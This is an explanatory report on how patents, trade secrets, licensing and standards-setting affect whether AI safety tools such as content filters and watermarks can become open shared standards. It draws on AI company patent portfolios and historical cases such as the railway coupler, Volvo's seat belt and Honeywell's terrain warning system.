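# Proprietary AI Safety Tools as Shared Standards: Patents, Open Reference Code and Lock-in

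## What makes a safety tool proprietary, open or a standard?

An AI safety tool is a method, program or device meant to prevent or detect harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a poison, a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks a picture as machine-made), and a suite of tests that measures how often a model gives dangerous answers. A tool is proprietary to the extent that somebody can keep others from using, copying or examining it, and open to the extent that nobody can. A standard is a specification that many parties follow so that their products work together or meet the same requirements.

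A tool can be both proprietary and a standard. *Standard Essential Patents*, a guide from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), lists Wi-Fi, USB and 4G among the standards that rely on patented inventions. Almost everybody uses these standards, even though companies own parts of them. Whether an AI safety tool could become both, and whether outsiders could still check that it works, depends a good deal on which kind of right covers each part of it.

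### What a patent covers

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, either a product or a process, that the state grants in exchange for disclosure. It generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, after which anyone may use the invention. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate it, and patent offices in many countries publish the application 18 months after filing. Patents are territorial, and no world patent exists, so a company that holds a patent only in the United States cannot stop anyone from using the method in Brazil. The owner is responsible for enforcing the patent, which means watching for infringers and taking them to court.

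The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) stresses that a patent gives its owner only a right to exclude others from making or selling the invention, not a right to make or sell it. If one inventor patents a way of scoring text for danger and a second patents an improvement on it, the second still needs the first one's permission to sell the improved version. In the United States, a patent owner can forbid others from making, using, offering for sale, selling or importing the invention. The restriction on use is awkward for safety work because running a method only to test whether it works still counts as using it.

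A patent's description explains how the invention works, and its claims define what the owner can forbid others to do. Newcomers often mistake the description for the claims. Under *Part II* of the European Patent Convention, the claims determine the extent of protection, and the description and drawings are used to interpret them. American courts also mainly compare the language of the claims with the accused product or process. A description may therefore discuss ten ways of filtering text while the claims cover only one, and competitors may use the other nine unless another patent covers them. A broadly worded claim can also cover products that the inventor never built.

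Software fits poorly into the patent system. According to WIPO, many countries refuse patents on computer programs and mathematical methods, some require an invention to have a "technical character", and others are more permissive. A safety method that is essentially a formula may therefore be patentable in one country but not in another.

### Copyright, trade secrets and certification marks

Copyright protects a program as a written work. It generally arises without registration, as soon as the programmer writes the code, and covers only the expression, not ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such. A competitor may therefore read published code, learn the method and write new code that does the same job. A patent on the method would stop that competitor, even one who had never seen the original program.

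Unlike patent protection, trade secret protection involves no public disclosure and lasts for as long as the owner keeps the secret. WIPO notes that many companies rely on copyright for the machine-readable form of a program and keep the human-readable source code secret. AI developers also commonly hold the data and procedures they use in training as trade secrets.

A certification mark shows that a product has met standards set by a certifying organisation, whereas an ordinary trademark identifies the product's maker. USPTO's *Certification mark applications* gives the example of an LG dishwasher that also carries the Energy Star. LG made the machine, and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which neither makes nor sells dishwashers, certified its energy efficiency. To register such a mark on the basis of existing use, the certifier must file a copy of its standards and declare that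 it does not produce or market the goods it certifies. The law firm Finnegan explains that the standards would lose their integrity if the same party set them and sold goods under them. Finnegan adds that a certifier must apply its criteria consistently and certify everybody who meets them. So an American company that invents a content filter can patent it, sell it and advertise it as safe, but it cannot register a certification mark for filters and use it on its own product.

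### The layers of a safety tool

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, that "open or closed?" is a badly formed question about an AI system, because each of the system's components has its own degree of openness. The components they list include computing hardware, data, source code, model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and operational controls such as content filters.

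A safety tool can be divided into several parts. The method is the idea of how the tool works, and a patent can restrict its use. The code is one way of writing the method down. The code is useless without certain values, such as the trained weights in a filter or, in many watermarks, the secret key that a detector needs to find the pattern. The test data are the examples used to measure the tool. Somebody may also hold the right to certify that a given copy of the tool passes.

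Developers already open some layers and close others. Nobel and colleagues point out that Mistral released the weights of its 7B model but withheld even information about the training data. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models but not their weights. Meta published the weights of Llama under a licence that requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate terms. A closed layer can also remove much of the value of an open one. For example, an open application built on a closed model inherits that model's limits on transparency. Critics use the term "openwashing" for advertising the open parts while staying quiet about the rest.

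Some layers may be closed for reasons other than greed, though. Public test questions can end up in training data, after which a high score means little, and publishing a watermark key may help forgers. Nobel and colleagues themselves deny that openness of any component is good in itself.

### An invented filter, taken apart

A hypothetical company called Tarn sells a content filter for chatbots. The filter splits each answer into passages, scores each passage for danger with a small trained model, adds up the scores over the whole conversation, and withholds the answer when the total passes a limit. The running total catches users who ask for something harmful in small, innocent-looking pieces. Tarn has a US patent claiming those four steps in combination. It publishes the code under a copyright licence that grants no rights under the patent. Tarn keeps the scoring model's weights on its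 own servers, and customers pay to send text there.

Anyone may inspect the patent and the code. A careful reader can check, for instance, whether the total resets when the user opens a new conversation, which would be a serious flaw. But nobody outside Tarn can examine the weights, and the code does not show whether the model scores Urdu as reliably as English.

A hospital in Ohio can download the code, but the code cannot score anything without weights. The hospital can train its own scoring model, but running the filter would then involve all four claimed steps and require a patent licence. Rewriting the program from scratch would not help, because the claim covers the method, not the code. Dropping the running total would take the hospital outside the wording of the claim, but it would also remove the one feature that made the filter worth copying. A hospital in a country where Tarn has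 no patent can train its own weights and use the filter without a patent licence.

Within Tarn's terms of service, a researcher with a paid account can test the service by sending it text and recording what it blocks. To find out why it fails, the researcher would probably want the weights, and Tarn decides who gets those. Nobel and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which has given strictly controlled access to selected research institutes, including the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

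Only Tarn and the companies it licenses may sell the filter in the United States, and even Tarn may not if somebody else holds an earlier patent on scoring text by the passage. Tarn could also grant an exclusive licence, which would give a single chatbot maker sole use of the filter. After 20 years the patent expires and the method becomes free for everyone to use, but access to the weights and the other layers does not change.

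### Three routes to a standard

Tarn's filter could become a standard in three ways. The simplest is common use, which creates a de facto standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2019) says in its training slides that this happens when a critical mass of users like a technology enough to adopt it. The second is approval by a standards body that follows official procedures, which creates a formal standard. A de facto standard can also become a formal one, as HTML and PDF did.

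The remaining route is a legal mandate. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), following a standard is voluntary unless national law or regulation requires it. ETSI (2023) reserves the term "de jure" for standards that legislation uses, though people sometimes apply it to every formal standard. A legislature can instead write a performance standard, a rule that states the result and leaves the method open.

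A standards body normally asks about patents before it approves anything, but nobody does when a tool becomes a standard through common use. Users may then learn of a patent or a price rise after they have built their products around the tool. Some companies want their tools to become standards this way. Nobel and colleagues read Meta's release of Llama as partly an attempt to make its design a de facto industry standard. They also cite CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming interface, which developers practically have to use on Nvidia chips and which makes it hard for them to move elsewhere.

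For a safety tool, the content of the standard matters as much as the route. CADE's *INSTAR*, a review of standards work in information technology, describes a good standard as one that is clear and testable and separates mandatory requirements from guidance. Reference code is a published working implementation that shows what a specification requires and against which others compare their own. It usually counts as guidance, which has consequences for patents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, classes implementation examples as "informative", meaning that they illustrate the requirements, while only the "normative" text contains them.

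### Necessary claims, FRAND and royalty-free

The promises that standards bodies ask of patent owners usually cover only necessary claims, which are the patent claims that anyone following the standard would have to infringe. W3C calls these Essential Claims. A claim qualifies only if there was no way to implement the normative text without infringing it, judged by the state of the art when the first review draft containing that text appeared. The definition excludes other claims in the same patent, claims on background technology such as chip manufacturing, and claims that someone would infringe only by copying an illustration.

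Suppose a standards body with a rule like W3C's requires a filter to cut answers into passages, score them with a trained model, total the scores over the conversation and block when the total exceeds a limit. Tarn's patent claim is then necessary to meet the standard, and any licensing promise Tarn has made applies to it. Suppose instead that the standard requires only that a filter block 99 per cent of a given set of dangerous answers, and the body publishes reference code that uses Tarn's method. If other methods can reach 99 per cent, the claim is not necessary, and Tarn doesn't have to license it to anyone. A performance standard like this avoids tying the public to one owner's method, but a developer who copies the reference code infringes the patent, even in good faith.

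Under the common patent policy of ITU, ISO and IEC, a patent holder has three options. It can offer to license the patent free of charge. It can offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, usually for a fee, a promise known as FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory). Or it can refuse both, in which case the standard may not include provisions that depend on the patent.

FRAND exists to prevent what economists call hold-up. Once an industry has built its products around a standard, the owner of a necessary patent claim could demand far more than the invention was worth when alternatives were still available. Brismark, Fogliacco and colleagues, in *Overview of SEPs FRAND Licensing and Patent Pools*, present the FRAND promise as the standards bodies' answer to that risk. The promise is imprecise. The ITU policy sets no price, leaves the bargaining to the parties, and includes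 a warning that the three bodies cannot verify the patent information they receive. WIPO reports that owners and users often disagree about which terms are FRAND, whether the patents are valid, and whether they are really essential. A promise to negotiate is much less useful than permission to a university group that wants to run a safety method next month.

Royalty-free licensing removes the fee, though other conditions may remain. W3C requires that the licence be available to everybody worldwide, without royalties, fees or other consideration, for the life of the patents. The owner may still demand a reciprocal licence from the user, suspend the licence of a user who sues over essential claims, and limit the licence to implementations of the standard. The commitment binds only companies that join the working group, and even they may exclude specific claims within 150 days of the first public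 draft.

Outside W3C, "royalty-free" can have a looser meaning. In April 2026 a group of AI companies launched the Shared AI License Foundation, a patent pool, which licenses several owners' patents as a group. *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, describes the pool's licence as worldwide and royalty-free. The licence applies only between the participating companies, nine at the time, and membership costs US$25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller firms. Both the fee and the restriction to members would fail W3C's definition. No standards body was involved, though CMS observes that the patent rules of the European bodies now writing AI standards could later lead to standard-essential patents in AI.

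### Paying for a tool and trusting it

The argument for letting Tarn keep others out is financial. Once knowledge is public, any number of people can use it at once, so competitors can copy an invention without sharing the cost of making it. WIPO argues that inventors who expect this will invest less or keep their work secret. Secrecy should concern anyone who wants safety methods to be free of patents, because a firm that cannot get a patent may hide its method, leaving no published description to criticise.

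A patent gives people almost no reason to trust a safety tool. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new, non-obvious and useful, not how many dangerous answers a filter lets through. Tarn can measure that, but it profits from a good result and can skew the result without lying, by choosing the test data or the laboratory or by publishing only the favourable runs. A safety claim becomes credible when people the owner did not choose have tried to break the tool and have been free to publish what they found. American certification law addresses this conflict of interest by barring certifiers from selling what they certify, but patent law has no similar rule.

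These two demands are easier to reconcile when a tool is protected by a patent than when it is protected by secrecy. A patent owner can license an invention for a defined purpose, so Tarn could let anyone test its method and still charge everyone who deploys it. But Tarn cannot show its weights to every critic and also keep them secret. The same is true of a watermark key or a private set of test questions.

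## How much of AI safety is patented, and what else keeps it closed?

As far as the public record shows, patents cover only a small part of the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose portfolios analysts have examined most closely. Both own a few patents on safety tools, and OpenAI has published some of its best-known alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developers intend. Much of the rest is closed because the companies keep their model weights and training data private.

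OpenAI's and Anthropic's portfolios are a tiny sample of AI patents. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), which studies AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023, attributes 220,463 to applicants in China, 80,371 to applicants in the United States and 16,689 to applicants in the European Union. The study sorts patents by country, industry and owner, not by purpose, so it can't show how many cover a content filter or a watermark. A developer who checked only those two companies' patents could still infringe somebody else's.

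### Patent counts at OpenAI and Anthropic

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (July 2026), by the patent advisory firm PatentVest, gives the most detailed count. It finds 69 patent families at OpenAI, each a group of filings that protect the same invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 of these itself, all since mid-2022, and acquired 16 with the chip startup Rain Neuromorphics and four with the database company Rockset. Because OpenAI often files one invention in several ways, PatentVest estimates that the 69 families contain only 34 to 36 distinct inventions.

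Most of OpenAI's own filings concern products, such as ChatGPT's memory, the Sora video generator and agents that operate a computer. PatentVest found no patent on a model's architecture, on the main training process or on an alignment method. Its explanation is that OpenAI patents what competitors can see and copy, and keeps the rest secret. This makes commercial sense because a company has to publish a training method to patent it, and would then struggle to find out whether rivals were using it inside their own data centres.

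PatentVest counts about 17 patent families at Anthropic. Anthropic itself filed about one of them, which covers an agent that operates software through its screen interface. Patent office records list IBM on the oldest of the others. GreyB, a patent research firm, counts 18 families, and several of the titles it lists are plainly about safety, including "Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Decoy Training" (an adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model fail), "Training A Question-Answer Dialog System To Avoid Adversarial Attacks" and "Mitigating Statistical Bias In Artificial Intelligence Models". If PatentVest is right that Anthropic's only original filing covers an agent, Anthropic acquired these safety patents from someone else, probably IBM.

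The totals depend on what one counts. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* lists 140 patents in 75 families, but patent offices had granted only 46 of the 140. Further down, the same page gives 110 patents and 58 families, apparently left over from an earlier version. Neither firm can see recent filings, since applications usually stay hidden for about 18 months, so PatentVest missed most of what OpenAI had filed since early 2025. PatentVest was also writing for investors, who want to know what OpenAI owns, and it worked mostly from the patents' descriptions, which are often broader than the claims.

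### The safety tools in OpenAI's portfolio

PatentVest's statement that OpenAI has no patent on an alignment method is easy to misread as "no patents on safety". Its own table has a group labelled "training/scaling/safety", with six filings. Half of them have little to do with safety: they cover speech recognition, the numerical representation of text for search, and a faster way of answering questions from the web. The others describe safety tools:

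- US patent 12387007 describes a program that removes personal information from text. A large "teacher" model learns to distinguish, for example, a public name in a news story from a private name in a medical record. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate those judgments and does the actual redaction, which makes the process cheaper.
- US patent 12406207 describes the platform on which users build their own versions of ChatGPT. One part is an evaluator model that checks each new assistant against OpenAI's policies before release.
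- US application 2024/0362421 describes a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. Its developers train it, use it to find errors in the training data, correct them and train it again until the results stabilise. They also look for cases where the classifier reacts to a single loaded word instead of the meaning of the passage.

Some patent applications for products also include safety features. One pending application, for an agent that clicks and types in other programs, includes a layer that checks the model's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous.

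OpenAI has also tried to patent at least one alignment method. IPqwery's *Openai Opco, LLC*, a database listing newer than PatentVest's analysis, includes an invention under 2025 titled "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies". OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) had introduced a method of that name, which teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used it on its o-series models. PatentVest may have missed the filing because of the publication delay. The title doesn't show whether OpenAI's claims might cover the whole method or only one way of producing the training examples.

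### Published methods and prior art

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of an alignment method that nobody owns. People say which of several answers from a model they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the original model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. OpenAI announced the results of training models this way in January 2022, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*.

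Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new by comparing it with prior art, meaning whatever was already public. As PatentVest points out, OpenAI published RLHF without patenting it, so the published method now counts as prior art against anyone's later patent applications, including OpenAI's. Anyone may use the method without asking OpenAI.

Prior art blocks a patent on what has already been published, but not on a new and non-obvious improvement. For example, a company could still patent a cheaper way of collecting human preferences, though others could keep using the old way. Publishing a method also doesn't cancel an older patent that covers one of its steps. OpenAI's own publications have become an obstacle to its patenting. PatentVest reports that OpenAI has to distinguish some of its filings on text editing and image generation from its earlier papers.

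US law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after they publish their invention, while European law generally does not. OpenAI could therefore describe deliberative alignment in December 2024 and still apply for a US patent during 2025. Applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so a developer who reads about a new safety method may have to wait two and a half years to learn whether its inventors have tried to patent it in the United States. A company that wants others to adopt its method could end the uncertainty by stating, when it publishes, that it has not applied for a patent and will not.

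### Provisional filings, applications and patents

In March 2026 a lone inventor announced 99 provisional patent filings on a safety architecture, a system design in which safety depends on how the parts are arranged. The announcement, *We filed 99 patents for deterministic AI governance (Prior Art vs. RLHF)* (genesalvatore, 2026), calls them "99 patents", but provisional filings are not patents.

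A provisional patent application in the United States secures a filing date. It doesn't need to contain claims, isn't examined by the patent office, and lapses after 12 months unless the inventor files a full application. A full application contains claims, which an examiner compares with the prior art and may reject. The applicant can't sue for infringement until the office grants a patent, and a court may still find it invalid.

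Two pending American applications show how difficult the examination can be for safety tools. Bank of America applied in February 2024 for a patent on a system for validating the outputs of language models. According to Prosecution Insights' *Intelligent Steward Platform for Validation of Large Language Model (LLM) Outputs*, a record of the case, the examiner had issued a final rejection for obviousness by May 2026. (A "final" rejection still leaves the applicant the options of appealing or paying for further examination.)

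Prosecution Insights also tracks a patent application whose claims include prompting a trained language model to generate text that contains restricted material. The applicant argued that this differed from an earlier invention because the text came from the same model that was being trained. It amended all 30 claims in March 2026, but the examiner found its arguments unpersuasive. Until a patent office grants such claims, other developers can use the method without infringing them.

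In the architecture behind the 99 filings, the language model can only propose actions to a separate program, which checks each one against a fixed set of rules and blocks any that break them. A fingerprint computed from the rules would reveal tampering, and the system records every decision in a log designed to make later alterations detectable. The inventor argues that training gives a model only a tendency to behave well, which a clever user may overcome, whereas a fixed rule gives the same result every time. That is a reasonable criticism of relying on RLHF alone. The hard part is writing rules that recognise a harmful action, and the announcement included no code or demonstration.

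A broad claim to this architecture would probably conflict with prior art. OpenAI's application on computer-operating agents, which includes a layer that checks a proposed action before it runs, became public in 2025, before the inventor's first filing on January 10, 2026. The inventor's design differs in that its rules are fixed and run in an isolated process, but a patent might cover only those differences. The earliest filings will lapse in January 2027 unless full applications replace them. An automated review on the site that carried the post estimated that a provisional filing costs about $300, so 99 of them would cost roughly $30,000, and turning them into examined applications would cost far more.

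The inventor also wrote humanitarian restrictions into the claims, intending to make it illegal to use the invention in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. But a claim defines what the owner can forbid, so limiting it to peaceful uses could leave weapons makers free to copy the design. To restrict them, the owner would need a claim that covers their use and would have to refuse them a licence.

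Filings like these can still hinder a shared standard. A standards group that hears of 99 filings can't read the claims, because provisional filings are not published and may have no claims. The group has to either wait or go ahead with a risk it can't measure.

### Secrecy and controlled access

OpenAI's content moderation tool shows that a patent may have little to do with whether a safety tool is open. The classifier application described above, which covers the tool, was still pending in PatentVest's list, and OpenAI has published a technical paper on how it built the classifier. Developers can use the current model for free, but they have to send their text or images to OpenAI, which does not release the weights. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes the training data only "at a high level", as a mixture of real-world data stripped of identifying details, expert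 labels and synthetic examples.

The data would be hard to replace. In a sample of user prompts that OpenAI examined, 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent involved hateful content with threats. At those rates, ten thousand prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats. A university group could follow the published method exactly and still lack the traffic needed to find enough cases, and a patent pledge would not change that.

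OpenAI holds a granted patent on a teacher and student arrangement for removing personal information. In 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a small model for the same job, with open weights, so anyone can download it and measure how often it misses a name. OpenAI has not said that Privacy Filter uses the patented arrangement, so the patent may not apply to it. Still, outsiders can examine Privacy Filter more closely than a safety tool for which OpenAI has only a patent application.

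Some access depends on who is asking. OpenAI lets only approved organisations use its classifier for images of child sexual abuse. This restriction makes sense because an offender with unlimited access could keep altering an image until it passed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises, under agreed rules on publication. Terms of service can place further limits on ordinary customers, including on what they may test.

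Even the published rules for a model's behaviour may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that its public version "may not include every detail" but is consistent with how OpenAI intends its models to behave. An outsider who sees a model refuse a request can't always tell whether the model made a mistake or followed an unpublished rule.

PARAT, a tracker of companies' AI activity, found that OpenAI's public AI research shrank by 11 per cent between 2020 and 2023, but its output on AI safety grew by 75 per cent. That growth was from a small base, as PARAT counts only 20 safety articles between 2015 and 2025. OpenAI seems to have become more willing to publish safety research while it withheld the models and data that others would need to check the results.

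For OpenAI, then, the evidence suggests that secrecy and controlled access are a larger barrier than patents. The comparison is inexact because patents are public and can be counted, but well-kept secrets can't be. There is also less evidence about other companies, and patents could still be a serious barrier for a small developer threatened with a suit.

### How companies handled AI patents in 2020

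Calvin and Leung (2020) ran into the same problem when they studied how companies protected their AI work. Their working paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, did not investigate trade secrets because information about them was so hard to get. They did observe that Microsoft, Google, IBM, Amazon and others were acquiring large numbers of AI patents even as they gave away much of their code and research.

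Calvin and Leung explained the patents mainly as a deterrent. A company with a large portfolio can answer a lawsuit with one of its own, and a senior patent lawyer at Google had compared the situation to "mutually assured destruction". Companies had some reason to fear lawsuits. In 2011, at the height of the legal battles over smartphones, Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation than on research and development. Companies also had commercial reasons to be open. Secretive employers had trouble hiring researchers, who wanted to publish, and Apple loosened its publishing rules in 2017. Free software also brought customers to a company's paid cloud services.

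OpenAI still describes its patents as defensive, and in 2025 it pledged to use them only that way. But *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, an August 2024 article on the intellectual property blog IPKat, had inferred from the company's filing strategy that it intended to enforce its patents, or at least wanted to be able to.

The bigger change is in what companies give away. Calvin and Leung sketched one future that combined patent lawsuits with secrecy, and another with more patent pools, like the one that AI companies launched in April 2026. But secrecy can spread without lawsuits. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can serve millions of customers, and let them use its safety tools, without handing over the weights.

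## Why did some patented safety devices become standard equipment and others not?

AI developers hold few safety patents, mostly recent ones, and nobody yet knows how the owners will behave if a patent covers something everybody needs. Older industries have already faced that situation. A railway coupler, a car seat belt, a cockpit warning system and a table saw brake each prevent a well-understood kind of injury, and each had a patent owner who could try to keep rivals from making it. The first three became standard equipment, but the saw brake did not, although its inventor had a working prototype in 1999.

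| | Railway coupler | Seat belt | Terrain warning | Saw brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent owner | McConway & Torley | Volvo | Honeywell | SawStop |
| What rivals could use | The shared outer shape, by 1888 | The whole design, free, by about 1963 | Paid licences for some rivals, from 2003 | A promised licence at 8 per cent, if a rule passed |
| Who tested it | The railways' own car managers | Volvo, from accident records | A government research centre, from accident records | The inventor; the regulator's staff estimated the benefits |
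| Legal requirement | US, 1893 | Germany, 1974; other countries at other dates | US, 2000 | None; US proposal withdrawn in 2025 |
| Time to wide use | About 40 years from the first patent | 15 years from launch to the German rule | 9 years from launch to the US deadline | Not reached |

### The railway coupler

American railway workers once had to stand between two cars as they came together and guide the link that joined them. *#267 Janney Coupler*, a history by the American engineering society ASME, calls this a major cause of injuries and deaths. Eli Janney patented an alternative in 1873. Each car has a hollow iron head with a pivoting hook, called the knuckle, that has an inner and an outer arm. When two cars meet, each coupler pushes the other's inner arm back into the head, where a latch catches it, and the outer arms stay hooked together.

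A railway coupler is useful only if it fits the one on the next car, and inventors had patented thousands of designs. In 1897 a federal court in Ohio, in *81 F. 706*, put the number of American coupler patents at 6,500, about 1 per cent of all the patents the country had issued. The managers who designed, bought and repaired the railways' cars could choose among them. These managers had formed the Master Car Builders Association in 1867, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, they put off the question of couplers year after year because their budgets favoured cheap cars. In 1885 they tested a selection of the better patented designs. They chose the Janney type in 1887 and made it their standard in 1888.

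The patent's owners had made that choice easier. In *Coup v. McConway & Torley Co*, Judge Buffington (1904) explained that the company had released the coupler's "general features" to the public so that other inventors could build on them, and that the association had then standardised its contour. He covers the release in a single clause and quotes no terms. The 1897 opinion shows that the association needed to fix only part of the design. Its model dealt mainly with the side of the head, the size of the knuckle and the length of the outer arm, the parts that have to fit another company's coupler. It left the inner arm and the lock to each manufacturer.

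So McConway & Torley gave up control of the coupler's shape but kept some control over the mechanism behind it. Janney had patented improvements in 1874, 1878, 1879 and 1882, including new locks. An American patent then lasted 17 years from grant, so the original one would have expired in 1890 anyway, but some of the later ones ran through most of the 1890s. Giving up the shape does not seem to have hurt the owners. By 1897 about a dozen kinds of automatic coupler were in profitable use, and the Janney was the most common.

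Inventors kept suing one another over the couplers' internal parts. In the 1904 case, John Coup accused McConway & Torley itself of copying his patented Janney-type coupler, which had a freely swinging joint behind the head to help trains round curves. Buffington found that the company's joint, which springs pulled back to the centre, was a different solution. The 1897 suit, over the shape of the inner arm and the lock, also failed. Both courts read the patents narrowly because so many earlier couplers existed, and neither dispute threatened the shape that all the cars shared.

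The association's resolution adopting the standard was only a recommendation, and few railways acted on it at first. Congress then passed the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required cars in interstate commerce to couple and uncouple without a worker's manual help but did not specify Janney's coupler. ASME dates the coupler's position as the industry standard to 1916, and Vantuono's *Mechanical focus* traces the modern American contour to the 1888 design. Because of the patent release, railways could obey the law without depending on a single supplier. It is less clear whether Congress would have passed the same law without the release.

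### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo's three-point seat belt is the best-known story of a company giving away a safety patent. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt with one strap across the lap and another across the chest, both fastening at one point beside the hip. Volvo applied for a Swedish patent in August 1958 and began fitting the belt in 1959. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says the company let the rest of the industry use it "without payment or claims".

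The state power company Vattenfall was working on seat belts before Volvo, though the popular version leaves this out. Worried by accidents among employees who drove for work, Vattenfall asked car makers in the early 1950s to provide belts. The manufacturers replied that belts would frighten motorists by suggesting that cars were dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then developed a diagonal chest belt, using dummies in cars dropped from a crane. Volvo fitted this belt to some models in 1958, and Vattenfall's own history says that Bohlin's design drew on its research. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says that the office's examiners were unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new, because another kind of three-point belt already existed.

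The legal form of Volvo's gift is unclear. Volvo Group describes free use but quotes no licence and gives no date for the offer. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* describes the company as "waiving its patent rights". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction cites a 2019 magazine article that describes an "open patent" which Volvo would not enforce. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from an American programme on inventors, places the decision around 1963. A waiver, a free licence and a promise not to sue would each let other carmakers fit the belt, but they aren't legally equivalent. A licence can carry conditions, and a promise not to sue might not bind a later owner of the patent. Nobody seems to have had reason to test the point in court. A company that wanted to follow Volvo's example today would find no legal text to use as a model.

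The timing also complicates the claim that the free patent spread the belt. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, by the German patent office (DPMA), says that more than three quarters of new cars in Sweden had safety belts by 1961. If Volvo opened its patent only in 1963, those belts can't have depended on free access to it. Many were probably Vattenfall's diagonal belts, since that type remained the norm in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s.

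Volvo produced the most influential evidence for its own three-point belt. In 1967 Bohlin, the belt's inventor, presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 per cent. Such a comparison can overstate a belt's benefit if careful drivers are more likely to wear one, and Bohlin was not a neutral judge. But anyone could make the belt and crash-test it, so regulators did not have to take Volvo's word. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to persuade the US National Highway Safety Bureau, and several other governments, to require three-point belts.

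Volvo charged no licence fee for its seat belt, but laws were still needed to get belts fitted and worn. Car makers feared for their sales, and many drivers thought the belt useless or an intrusion on their freedom. These objections had always mattered more than the cost of a licence. West Germany required belts in new cars from January 1974 and told people to wear them from 1976, and about 60 per cent did. After a fine of 40 marks took effect in August 1984, the figure rose above 90 per cent.

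### Honeywell's terrain warning

Crews sometimes fly a sound aircraft into a mountain they don't know is there, which the industry calls controlled flight into terrain. From 1974 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required large airliners to carry a ground-proximity warning system, which uses radar to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. Because the radar points only downwards, the system gives little warning of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 carrying the required system hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, and 159 people died.

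AlliedSignal, which merged with Honeywell in 1999, had already begun work on a better system. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the world's terrain, works out where the aircraft is heading and shows dangerous ground on a display. The first alert comes about a minute before impact, compared with about 15 seconds for the older device. AlliedSignal introduced it in 1996 as the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System.

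The FAA had the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, review past accidents and judge which ones each system could have prevented, instead of relying on the manufacturer's figures. In a group of 44 crashes of smaller turbine aircraft, Volpe judged that the older system could have prevented 33 and the enhanced one 42. Operators' associations objected that the new technology could therefore have prevented only nine more, and that bad weather, inexperience and broken procedures had caused many of the crashes. The FAA answered that crashes always have several causes. Volpe's figures are judgments about what a crew would have done with more warning, but they were made independently of the manufacturer.

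AlliedSignal was the only seller while the FAA was preparing its rule. Before the agency published its proposal, Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the average price was $92,500 and that the company had no plans to license production. Airlines were nevertheless willing to buy, and their trade association had already agreed to install the system voluntarily.

The final rule, the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), covers all American turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats, except in a few uses such as parachuting and crop-spraying. The FAA chose a broader name than AlliedSignal's because it expected other designs to appear, and its technical standard lets manufacturers design their own systems if they meet minimum performance requirements. The FAA also allowed a simpler, cheaper class of equipment for small aircraft. One association of operators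 had asked for a ten-year compliance period, arguing that only one product could meet the requirements. The FAA replied that several other companies had since developed systems and that the original manufacturer had already cut its prices in response. New aircraft had to comply by March 2002 and existing ones by March 2005.

In May 2002, Honeywell sued three of those rivals, Universal Avionics, Sandel and Goodrich, seeking damages and an order to stop their sales. Thousands of aircraft owners still had to buy a terrain warning system at the time. AIN's *Honeywell's TAWS suit riles competitors*, a trade report written soon afterwards, put the American market at some 18,000 aircraft and Honeywell's installed systems at well over 8,000. When the European Commission approved the Honeywell merger, it had required the company to give rival makers its interface technology for free. This helped rivals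 connect their devices to Honeywell's cockpit equipment, but it did not give them a license to the patents.

The five patents covered the look-ahead calculations and ways of displaying terrain. AIN's *Bitter fight over EGPWS patents triggers full-scale war of words*, written while the case was pending, quoted a Honeywell executive who said a competitor could build an approvable system without infringing them by using a single-colour display and finding the terrain with an infrared sensor instead of a stored map. Rivals doubted that anyone would buy such a system. The FAA did accept single-colour displays, so an alternative existed in principle. Under W3C's test, Honeywell's patent claims might therefore not have counted as necessary, in which case a standards body's usual licensing promise would not have covered them.

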